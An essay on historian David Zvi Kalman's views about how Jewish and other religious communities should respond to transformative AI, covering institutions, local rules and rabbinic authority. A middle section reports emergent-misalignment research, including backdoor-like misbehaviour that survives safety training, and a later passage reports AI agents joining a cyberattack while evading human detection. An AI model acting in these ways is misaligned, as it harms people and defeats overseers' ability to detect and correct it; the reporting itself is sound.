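# David Zvi Kalman on how religious communities should respond to transformative AI

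## Who is David Zvi Kalman, and why does he say religion must take AI seriously?

David Zvi Kalman, who also publishes as DZ Kalman, is a historian of Judaism and technology. He argues that religious communities need to work out their response to artificial intelligence before people's habits of using it are set. He is a research fellow at the Shalom Hartman Institute, a Jewish think tank and educational center, where he leads a research group on Judaism and AI. He is also a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. His doctoral dissertation at the University of Pennsylvania examined how Jewish law responded to new methods of keeping time. The Berkman Klein Center counts it among the first sustained studies of how Jewish history and the history of technology intersect.

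Much of his work is for a general audience. He hosts a podcast on religion and technology, *Belief in the Future*, and writes a newsletter, *Jello Menorah*. In 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, he published the essay "Computers can write Torah now — should we be excited or terrified?" Dan Friedman (2025), in a feature for the Jewish newspaper J., described him as "a lonely voice" on AI in those years. More religious leaders are now engaged with the subject, and in April 2026 he attended a private meeting that the AI company Anthropic held with leaders of several faiths, according to Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* (2026).

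His subject is what many researchers call transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change work, knowledge and social life on the scale of an industrial revolution. He relies on several Jewish terms to discuss it. Halakha is Jewish religious law, which rabbis have developed over many centuries by interpreting texts and ruling on new cases. A rabbi's written answer to a legal question is a responsum (plural responsa). Torah study, the study of the sacred texts, is a religious act in itself as well as a way to gain knowledge, and its traditional form is hevruta, study with a partner. Kalman also draws on the idea, from Genesis 1:27, that human beings have special worth because God made them in his image. He asks whether a machine could have moral status, a claim to have its own interests counted.

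### The argument from moral authority

Kalman made this case in *Judaism at the Speed of Technological Change* (2023), an essay in the Jewish journal *Sapir*. He argues that if Judaism is a moral force in the world, it cannot pick which moral problems to address. He finds it incoherent to hold that Judaism has something to teach about charity, abortion and immigration but nothing about AI, virtual reality or genetic editing. In his view, Jews need not agree about these issues, but their leaders need to form views before the public settles on how to use a technology. After that, they can only endorse or deplore positions that other people worked out. He concludes that a Judaism that cannot keep up "will become morally obsolete."

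The argument is most persuasive to readers who already want religion to address public life. Someone who thinks Judaism should govern only ritual and private conduct will reject its starting point. A reader who accepts it might agree that Judaism should address AI but still rank AI well below other problems.

As evidence that rabbis have been selective about which problems they address, Kalman compares their responses to the printing press and firearms, which both spread across Europe in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. Within a few decades of the press's invention, rabbis were using it to publish new books and reissue old ones. A few objected, including a brother of the Maharal of Prague, one of the most famous rabbis of the age. But rabbis worked with texts, and they could see that the press would change how they taught and who held power. Firearms changed war just as deeply, and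 there is evidence of Jewish gunsmiths and arms dealers as early as the 1420s. Yet rabbis wrote little about guns, and wrote it late, and they didn't seem to recognize how much more destructive weapons had become. Kalman thinks the obvious reason is that the press, unlike guns, affected the rabbis' own authority.

In an earlier interview with Rabbi Geoff Mitelman of Sinai and Synapses, a group that brings religion and science together, Kalman offered another explanation, which fits the evidence at least as well. Rabbis answered questions from individuals and did not make policy for states. Some of the first responsa on firearms, for example, concern who was liable when people shot each other by accident. For most of their history Jews had little political power, so rabbis had no ruler to advise about gunpowder. If so, their silence reflects the limits of their job more than a lack of interest,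 though two inventions are too few to show which explanation is right. The comparison still supports Kalman's argument, because American Jews now vote, lobby and run large organizations, and so no longer have that excuse.

Rabbis have responded to technology more often in modern times, but Kalman thinks their questions have stayed small. One of the first to acknowledge the Zeppelin asked only whether Jews could build a sukkah, the temporary hut of the autumn festival, beneath one. When radio arrived, rabbis discussed whether a cantor could lead a congregation over the air. For a great many devices, they have asked only whether a Jew may use them on the Sabbath. Technology comes up often in Jewish law. When Kalman charted the first fifty or so episodes of a podcast on which rabbis answer legal questions, about half the topics were technological. But he is bothered by how much the questions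 leave out. For example, a ruling on phones and the Sabbath doesn't help parents deal with what phones do to their children during the rest of the week.

Many Jews would reply that a small people should look after its own affairs, since nobody else will. Kalman built a talk, *Why a Jewish Response to AI Matters*, around this objection. According to the summary in the program published by Yeshiva University, the talk concedes that other faiths have far more political influence and that Jews have other urgent problems. In the Sapir essay, he answers that attention is not a fixed sum. A conversation about AI does not displace one about Israel, and it may draw in Jews who are not interested in the usual communal agenda. He adds that the covenant at Sinai binds Jewish identity to moral action in the world, so the flourishing of the Jewish people is not an end in itself. He also argues, on practical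 grounds, that Jewish problems are becoming harder to separate from general ones. Guns eventually affected Jews, the car and the suburb changed synagogue attendance, and most non-Orthodox synagogues now operate partly online.

The practical argument is the strongest of these because readers can accept it without sharing Kalman's theology. The claim about attention is the weakest, and he later undercut it himself. In an interview that became the Shalom Hartman Institute's *Staying Human in the Age of AI* (2025), he said Jewish thinkers had been slow to address AI because war and antisemitism had kept them busy. This implies that their time is limited, even if the topics they could address are not.

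He has also lowered his estimate of what a small community can achieve. "If we are fast, we can change the world," he wrote in 2023, citing Rabbi Abraham Joshua Heschel's influence on civil rights. The next year, he argued in *Jews Aren't Loud Enough about AI* (Kalman, 2024), a reply to the computer scientist Moshe Koppel, that Jews could help the wider world only if they learned to speak about AI in language non-Jews understand. In a 2025 op-ed for J., he told readers not to expect Jewish thought "to sway AI development directly." He put his hope instead in communities that decide for themselves what they want from technology.

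### The harms he names

Kalman lists AI's harms most plainly in his October 3, 2025 interview with Yehuda Kurtzer, the president of the Hartman Institute. He puts dehumanization first. He thinks AI's whole commercial appeal is that it can do what people do without anyone having to treat it as a person. Once a machine produces lessons, research or prose this way, it becomes easy to think less of the people who do the same work, and they may come to feel inadequate. He expects employers to try AI on every job, and he suspects that society should leave some jobs to people even where AI does them well.

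He also expects AI to eliminate entry-level jobs and much creative work, and to erode skills that people now take for granted. He compares it to an addictive drug, whose user at first enjoys both its effects and a healthy body, before the drug damages the body. Today's workers learned to write without AI and can now use it to supplement that skill, but students who rely on it through high school and college will not have the same skill to supplement. Younger employees, he says, use AI more than their seniors and are also more likely to suffer from it as they try to advance in their careers.

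Antisemitic output is the harm of particular concern to Jews. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler on the social network X, called itself MechaHitler and advocated a new Holocaust. Kalman responded that week with *The antisemitic spree by Elon Musk's Grok xAI makes it clear*, an op-ed for the Jewish news agency JTA. He argued that because Jews are a small and unevenly spread minority, the media strongly shape what other Americans think of them, and AI supplies a growing share of the media. He also argued that readers who know to discount a slur from a notorious antisemite or a fringe website might take the same slur for public consensus when it comes from a chatbot that sounds confident and neutral.

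In October he found some comfort in research on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals and values its makers intend. He recalled a study in which a model that learned one kind of bad behavior also behaved badly in other ways, so that it wrote faulty code and was misogynistic, racist and antisemitic. Kalman inferred that developers are steering their models toward some general idea of the good. If so, their efforts will counter antisemitism "in aggregate," even when no developer has Jews in mind.

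He almost certainly meant the work on "emergent misalignment" that Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI released in February 2025. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes the work. The researchers took GPT-4o, a model then used in most versions of ChatGPT, and trained it further on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The examples didn't label the code as insecure, and they had nothing to do with Nazis or murder. The retrained model praised the Nazis and advised a user who was fed up with her husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. It gave such answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never gave them.

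Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found a likely mechanism in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They compared the model's internal activity before and after the bad training and found patterns that correspond to characters the model had absorbed from its original training text, above all a "toxic persona" typical of morally questionable speakers. Narrow bad training strengthens that character, which brings out its other traits too. Amplifying the pattern made a normal model misbehave, and suppressing it improved a misaligned one. Narrow good training also improved the model's behavior more broadly. After 120 examples of secure code, the misaligned model gave almost no bad answers, and after a similar number of examples of accurate health advice, which has nothing to do with code, only 0.5% of its answers were bad.

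This evidence supports Kalman in that bad behaviors in a model tend to occur together, and to a degree so do good ones. But Wang and colleagues also found that different bad datasets produced different mixtures of misbehavior, which is hard to reconcile with a single scale from good to evil. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the effect as broad but uneven.

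Repair can also be superficial. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the insecure-code training, for instance by asking for an answer formatted as code.

Tests on antisemitism give Kalman's hope even less support. Between August and October 2025, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a Jewish civil rights organization, tested six leading models in more than 25,000 exchanges. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) reports gaps in all six. Anthropic's Claude scored highest, with 80 out of 100. The models were better at refuting old slanders, such as the claim that Jews control the media, than at countering extremist material or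 what the ADL classes as anti-Zionist bias.

Tel Aviv University's *What's in a Name?* (2026) describes a subtler failure. Michael Gilead and Gal Gutman had models write short biographies for Jewish and non-Jewish names, removed the names, and had models rate the characters. The models rated characters who had originally had Jewish names as more intelligent, powerful and privileged, and likened them to figures such as Walter White, the drug-making chemist of *Breaking Bad*, and the mafia boss Michael Corleone. No single biography was openly antisemitic. Training a model not to act like a villain would not obviously remove such a stereotype.

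Kalman had read the same research as a warning three months earlier. In the JTA op-ed he cited the grouping of "evil" outcomes as a reason for alarm, because a model that goes wrong in one respect may also start to sympathize with Nazis, and a minor change to Grok's code may have been enough to cause this. The two readings are compatible, but the warning has better support because it requires only that faults spread, not that developers' repairs hold up in every setting, as the hopeful reading does.

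### From little change to extinction

When Kurtzer asked where AI would be in five years, Kalman replied that nobody knew where it would be in three. He described possibilities ranging from AI staying at its 2025 level but becoming more deeply integrated into companies and society, to "everyone on earth being dead." He mentioned Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI-risk writer who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, in connection with the second possibility. Kalman was reporting the range that other people discuss and gave no probabilities. He added that the uncertainty helps technology companies because it keeps everyone else from picturing clearly what is about to happen.

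Kurtzer was more skeptical. Book titles about the end of civilization reminded him of religious apocalypse and of Y2K, the fear that computers would fail on January 1, 2000, because many stored the year as two digits. "They thought we were all gonna die on Y2K," he said. The comparison is a fair caution about confident prophecy, but a poor guide to AI. Programmers knew what the Y2K fault was and when it would cause failures, and they spent years fixing it beforehand, whereas an AI catastrophe has no known date and no agreed way to prevent it.

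AI has already progressed beyond the low end of Kalman's range, in which it would stay where it was when he was interviewed in October 2025. That month, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* records later highs of 4.17% and then 15.8%, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for that model in November 2026. Better software around the models accounts for part of the rise, and the best agent still falls short on most of the projects. The index also doesn't measure hiring or the risk of extinction. Still, a sixteenfold increase in thirteen months makes Kalman's worry about jobs harder to dismiss.

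Kalman's case would hold even if AI posed no risk of human extinction. In the J. op-ed he addressed readers who "do not believe" that advanced AI threatens humanity's existence, and pointed out that widely available tools already give individuals new ways to hurt others from a distance. His Sapir argument does not rely on human extinction, and he applies it equally to social media and gene editing. His case depends on the claims that AI changes how people live and that norms for its use harden quickly. The first is now difficult to dispute. For the second, he relies mostly on the single, vivid precedent of social media.

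### Why Jewish institutions lag

Kalman told Kurtzer that the Jewish conversation about AI felt "a little bit behind." Mormons, Muslims, Protestants and Catholics were addressing it at an organizational level, while Jews mainly discussed how to use AI in education, much as they had once welcomed email and social media as ways to send out sermons. He sees a danger in this, because people who adopt a tool to use it as its makers intended find it harder to notice what is wrong with it.

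Kalman blames the delay mainly on the war in Gaza and the antisemitism that came with it, which had occupied Jewish thinkers for most of the three years since ChatGPT appeared. He also sees an older cause, which Judaism shares with other religions that predate the Industrial Revolution. They developed when life changed slowly enough for rules to stay largely fixed, and they now struggle when moral questions change every few years. There is also the question of who should do this work. In one of Kalman's favorite responsa, a rabbi in Cairo who was asked about using electricity on the Sabbath and festivals first complains that he has a job and that these are hard questions, and then answers.

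*Rabbinic Discourse on Artificial Intelligence is Upside-Down (Part 1)*, an essay from the newsletter of the Rishonim podcast, gives a similar picture. It ranks four questions about AI from least to most important: whether it can help with Torah study and other commandments, whether it has a soul, whether it will take people's jobs, and whether it could cause a catastrophe. It argues that rabbis have written most about the first question and almost nothing about the last, and it names three exceptions, including Kalman.

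In June 2026, Jewish Insider found no Jewish statement on AI with nearly the reach of the 42,000-word encyclical Pope Leo XIV had issued the month before. "It's not clear whose job it is to think about this," said Sara Wolkenfeld, chief learning officer of the online text library Sefaria. The contrast is partly structural, since Judaism has no pope. Kalman sees some benefit in that. He wrote in a response to the encyclical, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *14 mostly Jewish thoughts on the Pope's AI Encyclical* (2026), that Judaism's "smallness and decentralization" leave room for many little experiments.

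Haredi communities, strictly Orthodox groups that often restrict new technology, have moved faster. Friedman reports that the rabbinical court of the Skverer Hasidim in New York banned AI in 2023, though only as an extension of its existing ban on unfiltered internet. By October 2026, Byron (2026) was describing Haredi rabbis who regard AI as a threat to the entire social fabric, in *The Jewish Case Against AI*. The Skverer court could act quickly because it already had rules about technology and the authority to enforce them. This is some evidence for Kalman's view that institutional obstacles hold other Jews back.

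In *Jews are having the wrong conversation about artificial intelligence*, Hollander (2026), a rabbi, writes that classes and sermons on AI multiplied over the past year. But Hollander complains that they dwell on philosophical questions such as what it means to be human, when Jews should be exploring and advocating for what it would take to protect humanity. The criticism also applies to Kalman, who said in the Hartman interview that what it means to be created in the image of God matters to him far more than how AI fits into halakha.

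## What does he want religious communities to do?

Kalman's advice starts from the view, explained most fully in his Shalom Hartman Institute interview, that religious institutions respond to new technology too late. A technology firm releases a product with no clear ethical rules for its use. The public makes do with the moral ideas it already has, and habits form. By the time religious institutions decide they should say something, nearly everyone is using the product and few will change their behavior. Kalman concludes that ethicists have to work at least as fast as technology companies.

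Kalman thinks religious communities can prepare for a technology before it arrives, because people usually imagine it decades before anyone builds it. Religious thinkers could have asked long ago how people should behave in a world with today's AI. He accepts that their first answers would be flawed, and wants them to release those answers anyway and improve them as people respond, as software companies do with their products. He also wants them to describe the future they want as vividly as the companies describe theirs, because he thinks objecting to someone else's vision isn't enough.

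Some Christians share this idea. *Tech is turning increasingly to religion*, in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, resolved in 2023 to "proactively engage and shape" new technologies before they affected its churches.

But being early may not be enough. In his 2024 reply to Koppel, Kalman notes that Norman Lamm, a leading American rabbi, and Azriel Rosenfeld, a rabbi and computer scientist, were writing about artificial life in the 1960s. He counts at least a dozen articles on Judaism and AI in academic or religious-law journals since then. These articles had little effect on the discussion after ChatGPT appeared, because the new writers mostly hadn't read them.

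Kurtzer said that people debated the ethics of nuclear weapons while the bomb was being developed, but the debate didn't determine whether governments built or used it. Most of the ethicists he knew at social media companies had left. He asked whether anything could restrain technology against market pressure. "Not really," Kalman replied. He didn't think anyone could do much about a technology once it was on sale, which limited what a conversation about AI could achieve. He was turning to technologies that most people can't yet buy, such as gene editing of future children and glasses with built-in screens. He wanted communities to discuss the glasses before a hundred million people owned them.

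This concession is too strong, and taken literally it would make most of his work on AI pointless. Two examples from the same interview show that people can act late and still change something, though only after much of the harm has happened. The high school of Kurtzer's son banned smartphones from its building in 2025, nearly two decades after they went on sale. Kalman mentioned AI tools that digitally undress people in photographs, which many places are now regulating although they are already available. People also keep finding new uses for AI, such as chatbots that imitate dead grandparents, and habits around those have barely formed. So communities can still decide how to treat particular uses of AI, even if they can't decide whether companies build it.

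### The institutions he wants to build

In his 2023 Sapir essay, Kalman proposed a new Jewish organization, part think tank and part research lab. It would bring venture capitalists and technology workers together with scholars, journalists, policy specialists and communal leaders. They would study inventions that are still close to science fiction, and he accepts that some of these would never appear. The lab would also help keep scholarship from being forgotten, because people who now write about AI in isolation would respond to one another.

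The organization would give rabbis, educators and nonprofit staff technical knowledge, time to think and the support of their peers. The technical knowledge is clearly needed. Zvika Krieger, a Berkeley rabbi and former director of responsible innovation at Facebook, told Jewish Insider that Jewish discussions of AI are like "the blind leading the blind" and that he is often the only participant who has worked at a technology company.

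Kalman wants Jewish schools to have curricula that connect Judaism and technology. Torah classes already compare texts written in very different technological conditions, so teachers could raise the subject without adding a new course. He also wants Jewish studies scholars at universities to work with engineering schools, because many future engineers will never take a class in religion or ethics.

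The projects he has helped build so far are more modest. Besides leading Hartman's research group, he helps Sinai and Synapses develop Jewish ways of teaching about technological change, according to Berkman Klein Center's *DZ Kalman*.

### Local rules and the class without phones

Kalman puts most of his hope in rules that communities make for themselves. In the 2024 essay, he argues that individuals struggle to limit their own use of a technology when doing so hurts their social or professional lives. Companies would have to act against their financial interests, and governments are slow and partisan. A school or congregation can act quickly, and its rule relieves members of the pressure to do what everyone else is doing.

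His example is a class in which no child has a phone. Suppose the class has twenty children, and every family would prefer to wait a few years before buying a phone. If nineteen of the children already have one, the parents of the twentieth will probably give in, because their child is missing the group chat. Waiting is easy when nobody has a phone, since there is no chat to miss. No single family can bring that about, but a principal or a parents' group can, by getting all the families to agree at once. The rule then needs little enforcement, because children no longer miss out by not having a phone.

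Much AI use in schools doesn't work this way. A student who has a chatbot write an essay gets an advantage even if everyone else writes their own, and teachers may not be able to tell. A school therefore has to keep enforcing a rule against AI essays. The phone example applies better to AI products that children adopt because their friends have them.

Schools can also make good rules about the wrong device. In Sapir's *Those Who Can Teach* (2026), a campaigner for phone-free schools concludes that the laptops schools give students, most often Google Chromebooks, were a bigger problem than phones: "while we were focused on the deck chairs, the whole ship was sinking." This is a difficulty for Kalman's plan, because the institutions he trusts to make the rules also gave students the laptops.

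Haredi communities have the most experience with rules of this kind. Kalman exempts them from his complaint that rabbis have said little about healthy use of social media, and The Forward's *David Zvi Kalman* page lists an essay titled "What Hasidim can teach everyone about staying safe on the Internet." Their recent rules on AI are much stricter than anything he proposes. Byron reports that in January 2026, elders of four Hasidic dynasties met other Haredi leaders in Lakewood, New Jersey, and planned a communal fast to protest AI. In February, senior rabbis of the Gur Hasidim called AI "the evil inclination of our generation" and forbade all interaction with it, according to Israel National News' *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence* (2026). In May, the head of the Satmar Hasidim told his followers to avoid phones that come with AI apps installed.

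These communities also use technology to enforce their rules, including phones without web browsers. But Israel National News reports that the Lakewood rabbis were alarmed to learn that people could reach AI from such a phone by calling a number. In Israel, a rabbinical committee gets such numbers blocked, but the United States has no equivalent.

Even so, Spiriton (2026) reports in *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend* that AI has already entered Haredi society in Israel, and that the rabbis think their campaign to ban it began "far too late." The Forward considers a total ban on AI no more likely to succeed than one on the internet. Its reporter Louis Keene told Byron that the strictness of a rule doesn't matter if nobody observes it.

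The Haredi experience supports Kalman's claim about timing, since even rabbis with unusual authority struggle once people have started using a product. It also suggests that authority isn't enough. Kalman would rather have rules come from discussion among the people who must live with them. People may follow such rules more willingly, but the Haredi experience can't show this.

### Can a community speed up its morals?

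Kalman calls his program "accelerating" Judaism, but he writes in the same essay that public morality "can't be sped up, and it can't be nationalized." People develop moral intuitions slowly, through experience and conversation. He says a thousand op-eds about AI in the classroom can't replace a hundred teachers who spend several years trying out policies and assignments.

The two claims are compatible if one is about preparation and the other is about the experiments themselves. Scholars can think ahead and institutions can train leaders sooner, so that communities start more experiments and start them earlier, but the experiments still take years. Kalman counts a resulting patchwork of different rules as a success, because each community will have chosen how to use the technology and others can copy what works.

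This plan is reasonable for phones, which do much the same things from year to year, but AI changes during the experiment. Suppose a teacher began working out rules in 2023 for chatbots that drafted essays. By late 2026, the students would have access to agents that can complete many professional freelance projects, and some of the teacher's early findings would no longer apply. The teacher would still have a better understanding of why students should do the work themselves.

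Kalman moved toward this view in 2024, when he wrote that Jewish leaders should first formulate basic moral attitudes, from which they could later derive rules. He considered this a task for aggadah, the stories and moral reflection of rabbinic tradition, more than for halakha, Jewish law. Attitudes should go out of date more slowly than rules, but they don't settle which uses of AI a school principal should allow next term.

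His advice on institutional policy has the same limitation. When Kurtzer asked for three Jewish principles that a synagogue or school should put in its AI policy, Kalman offered two. The first is to value humans first, by making sure that AI doesn't take away people's dignity. He warned that this can happen subtly, when a machine takes over part of someone's work and leaves that person feeling inadequate. The second is to talk with one another about AI. Colleagues often discover only when they are in a room together how differently they use it and how much they disagree about what should be allowed.

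Kurtzer had already raised cases that show how hard the first principle is to apply. Jewish day schools can cost $40,000 a year, and AI might cut costs by letting a teacher manage several classes. That could diminish the teacher's work, but it could also let the school admit families who can't afford it now. A rabbi might use AI to save time and spend that time visiting the sick. Valuing humans first doesn't settle either case, because some people would benefit and others would lose whether or not the community used AI. Kalman answers that each community has to say what it values in an activity, as he does when he argues that rabbis should write their own sermons. The second principle gives communities a way to do this, though a school's staff meeting won't include the families who can't afford the tuition.

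### Influence on the outside world

In 2023 Kalman expected Jewish communities to influence the wider world by responding quickly to new technologies. Where they agreed about a technology, he thought, they could put direct pressure on politicians and technology firms. By March 2024 he was worried that the people making the biggest decisions about AI, in governments and large companies, don't ask rabbis for guidance. A rabbi might rule on whether a family may feed a dead parent's writings into a chatbot, so that the grandchildren can "speak" to it, without asking whether companies should sell such systems at all. He therefore wanted Jewish leaders to answer some questions in terms other than halakha (Jewish law).

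That September, Kalman (2024) added in *On AI, Jewish Thought Has Something Distinct to Say* that religious thinkers must choose whether to be "ethical leaders or ethical followers." He thought those who say only that AI should not exploit the weak are repeating what everyone already believes. He was more interested in positions that other people don't hold.

After an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Kalman concluded that governments saw AI as a matter of national security and would not slow it down. In an op-ed in J. that year, he gave up on swaying AI development directly but still gave religious communities an indirect role. He argued that experts can write policies against encouraging self-harm because the value behind them is clear, but can't write policies that address people's unease about romantic relationships with robots until the public works out what it wants.

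In late March 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI company, invited about 15 Christian leaders to its San Francisco headquarters to give advice. They discussed how its chatbot, Claude, should respond to people who are grieving or at risk of harming themselves, according to Brussels Signal's *AI firm Anthropic turns to Christian leaders for advice on AI morality* (2026). Kalman attended a second two-day meeting in April, whose guests included Hindus, Sikhs, Muslims and Latter-day Saints. He told Jewish Insider little about it because the participants had been promised privacy, but he later wrote that he had arrived skeptical and left hopeful. In a passage quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *Faith in Anthropic*, he foresees a revolution in which Silicon Valley "stops seeing religious wisdom as niche and divisive" and treats it as a way to understand human beings.

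His mood has clearly changed since the J. op-ed, but his position may not have changed, since a company can find religious advice interesting without letting it affect what it builds.

A separate project, the Faith-AI Covenant, has a more formal goal. Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive and a key partner in the project, told the Associated Press that she wants an eventual "set of norms or principles" that companies will follow. The Geneva-based Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities held its first roundtable in New York that spring with representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI. Rabbi Diana Gerson, who took part, noted that religious communities have different priorities.

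Critics doubt that such meetings change anything important. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, called them a distraction "at best." Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute objected that the meetings start from the assumption that companies will build these systems. Alex Pascal, the executive director of the Berkman Klein Center, where Kalman is a fellow, told Jewish Insider that a few people design and deploy AI for everyone else. He hoped the clergy were telling the companies that this power should not stay with so few people.

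At least one of the guests, Rabbi Mois Navon, challenged Anthropic on something basic. Navon, a former senior figure at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, told Anthropic's founders that if they believed Claude was human, they were in effect employing slaves, according to ynet's *אנשים יוצרים קשר רגשי עם הבינה המלאכותית, אבל ה–AI לא חי* (2026). It is much less clear what the company did with the guests' advice. Participants in the March meeting believed Anthropic's interest was genuine, but one of them said in Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* that the meeting left open what to do with the information.

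The best evidence of real influence is the Associated Press's report that religious and ethics leaders helped to write the "constitution" describing the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. But Anthropic published the constitution in January, so it isn't evidence that the spring meetings had any effect. The promise of privacy makes any effect harder for outsiders to trace. It also fits poorly with Kalman's view that communities should work out their values together, because his own community can't examine what he and the other guests told the company.

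Pope Leo XIV released his encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on May 25, 2026. Harvard Divinity School's *HDS Professors Clooney, Zegarra Reflect on Pope Leo's AI Encyclical* (2026) describes its call for protections for the people most vulnerable to AI. In his response, Kalman again focused on local work. He wrote that he wanted local religious leaders to "play with AI in both ideas and activities," as the Berkman Klein Center quotes him, and did not ask for a Jewish equivalent of the encyclical. But other communities can learn from small experiments only if somebody records and compares them. His proposed think tank could do that. Without one, the experimenters may forget one another's work, as earlier Jewish writers on AI did.

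### Kosher supervision as a model

On *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI and law, Kalman (2026) discussed kosher agencies, Jewish institutions that already regulate large companies. These agencies check that food producers' ingredients and methods comply with Jewish dietary law. When an agency certifies a new factory, it identifies what Jewish Action calls "critical control points," the stages at which something could make the product unkosher. Shoppers can then rely on the agency's symbol without knowing anything about the factory.

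An AI certifier modeled on religious food certifiers might inspect how a company chooses its training data, tests a model and decides to release it. The precedent is encouraging because manufacturers who don't share a religious minority's beliefs will accept inspection to win its members as customers. But food certification depends on people who refuse to buy uncertified food, and an AI certifier would need customers who are as firm about refusing uncertified AI.

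It would also need a standard. Kosher inspectors apply a law that existed long before factories, but nobody has agreed on what a certified AI must do. Kalman wrote in 2024 that Jews broadly understand the social and religious value of the Sabbath, but that kosher law has no agreed purpose. If an AI certifier's rules also lacked an agreed purpose, it could check every procedure carefully and still approve a product that harms its users.

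### The case for political advocacy

In November 2026 Hollander called for something more direct, a campaign for AI safety like the Jewish campaigns for civil rights and action on climate change. One of his reasons is an incident in July, when 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents helped plan and carry out a cyberattack on the software company Hugging Face and tried to avoid human detection.

A congregation can decide how its members use AI, but its own rules won't protect them from an attack like that. Kalman made much the same argument in 2024, when he wrote that "responding only with regard to individual activity is simply inadequate," and his 2023 program included pressure on politicians. He and Hollander disagree mainly about where a small community should put its effort.

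Kalman's answer in 2025 depended on his belief that governments would not restrain AI. That was a fair reading of the Paris summit, but the politics have changed. By the time Hollander wrote, Senator Bernie Sanders was calling for legislation to slow AI development, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described to the UN Security Council how people might lose control of advanced models. American Jewish organizations, which already know how to lobby, therefore have better reason to lobby for AI laws now than when Kalman wrote his op-ed. They would still have to decide which laws they want, and the local discussions he recommends are one way to do that.

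## How does he expect AI to change religious authority, study and preaching?

AI can now imitate how rabbis rule on questions of law, teach texts and preach. Kalman expects it to weaken their legal authority but thinks it could deepen the study of texts. He wants rabbis to use it only for research when they prepare sermons.

### Legal authority when arguments are cheap

Kalman noticed the threat to authority in 2021, when he gained early access to GPT-3, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT. In The Forward's *Computers can write Torah now*, he describes asking it for texts in the style of the ancient rabbis. In one, Rabbi Yehuda proves from Deuteronomy and Proverbs that women will one day be men's equals. In another, the sage Shammai discusses a wall to keep out immigrants. Kalman ran the program about a dozen times for each text and chose versions that cited real verses, because it regularly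 made verses up. He points out that a reader might easily believe an invented verse from Leviticus telling the Israelites to fence their border.

Kalman argued that Jews had rarely needed to ask where a religious text came from, because writing one convincingly took years of learning. A rabbi who could compose a responsum showed by doing so that his advice deserved attention. Once a machine can produce the style of such texts, the style is no longer evidence of the writer's learning. Rejecting machine-made texts wouldn't change this, because readers would still need other evidence that a learned person wrote the text in front of them.

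In the 2025 Shalom Hartman Institute interview, Kalman described AI as the latest step in a fifty- or sixty-year process of making Jewish legal texts easier for non-specialists to use. Kurtzer recalled the Bar Ilan Responsa Project, a searchable collection that came on floppy disks, and then Sefaria's free online library. These tools helped people find sources, but users still had to understand them and build an argument from them. With AI, users don't need to know Hebrew or Jewish law to get a learned answer that supports what they already wanted to do.

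The change matters more because Jewish law now depends heavily on texts, and AI has made textual arguments, unlike family customs, easy to generate on request. According to 18Forty's summary, the historian Haym Soloveitchik argues that European Jews mostly learned the law by imitating their parents, and that authority shifted toward texts in America after the Second World War.

Kalman worries that AI could make Jewish law more conservative. A rabbi who wants to revise a rule has to persuade others with an argument from the sources. If AI lets anyone produce such an argument for any position, people may stop trusting all of them. Existing rules would then stay in place because they need no new argument.

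Michael Broyde, a law professor at Emory University and former director of a leading American rabbinical court, ran a trial in 2023 that tests part of this reasoning. In *AI and Jewish Law*, he describes asking ChatGPT whether a kohen, a man of priestly descent, may give the priestly blessing in synagogue if he is married to another man. Almost nobody had written about the question, so the model couldn't simply repeat a published answer. Broyde's own article on it had concluded that Jewish law permits the blessing, although a community may forbid it when circumstances require.

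Broyde gave the model relevant legal sources to translate, none of which discussed the case, and then asked it for an answer in about 500 words. Over two attempts, its answers included the main point. Most sins don't disqualify a kohen from giving the blessing, but breaking the special rules for priests can, and the ban on sex between men applies to all Jewish men, not only priests. The model's answer was that the kohen could technically still give the blessing. A longer essay it wrote was weaker. When Broyde asked for the strongest argument against allowing it, the response included a concern that wasn't in any of his sources, that the community would seem to approve of the marriage.

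So one user got a competent argument for each side in a single conversation, much as Kalman describes. But an expert had to set this up. When Broyde's colleague Paul Wolpe asked the question without supplying any sources, the answer was "almost worthless as a matter of Jewish law." A friend of Broyde's added that much of the work was picking a few relevant texts out of a vast literature. Finding those texts is less of an obstacle now that AI tools can search large libraries of Jewish texts.

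Kalman thinks people with expertise still have an advantage, because users can't easily tell when AI is wrong about something they don't understand themselves. He mentions people who know no physics but come away from a chatbot convinced they have made a breakthrough in it. Broyde put his question to RavGPT, a chatbot that specializes in Jewish law, and it answered that the kohen could not give the blessing. He calls the answer well written but plainly wrong. He could judge it because he had researched the question, but a layperson would have had little reason to doubt it.

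Whether arguments that AI can easily generate lead to conservatism depends on what people trust in a ruling. Broyde endorses Rabbi David Cohen's view that a rabbi must take religious responsibility for a ruling and find the right answer for the person who asked. On this view, the rabbi may even rely on a minority opinion in a time of need. Such leniency rests on the rabbi's judgment and knowledge of the questioner, and an abundance of AI-generated arguments doesn't make either less valuable. Kalman's prediction is most plausible for reformers without an established position, who would suffer more because they have little besides their arguments to persuade people with.

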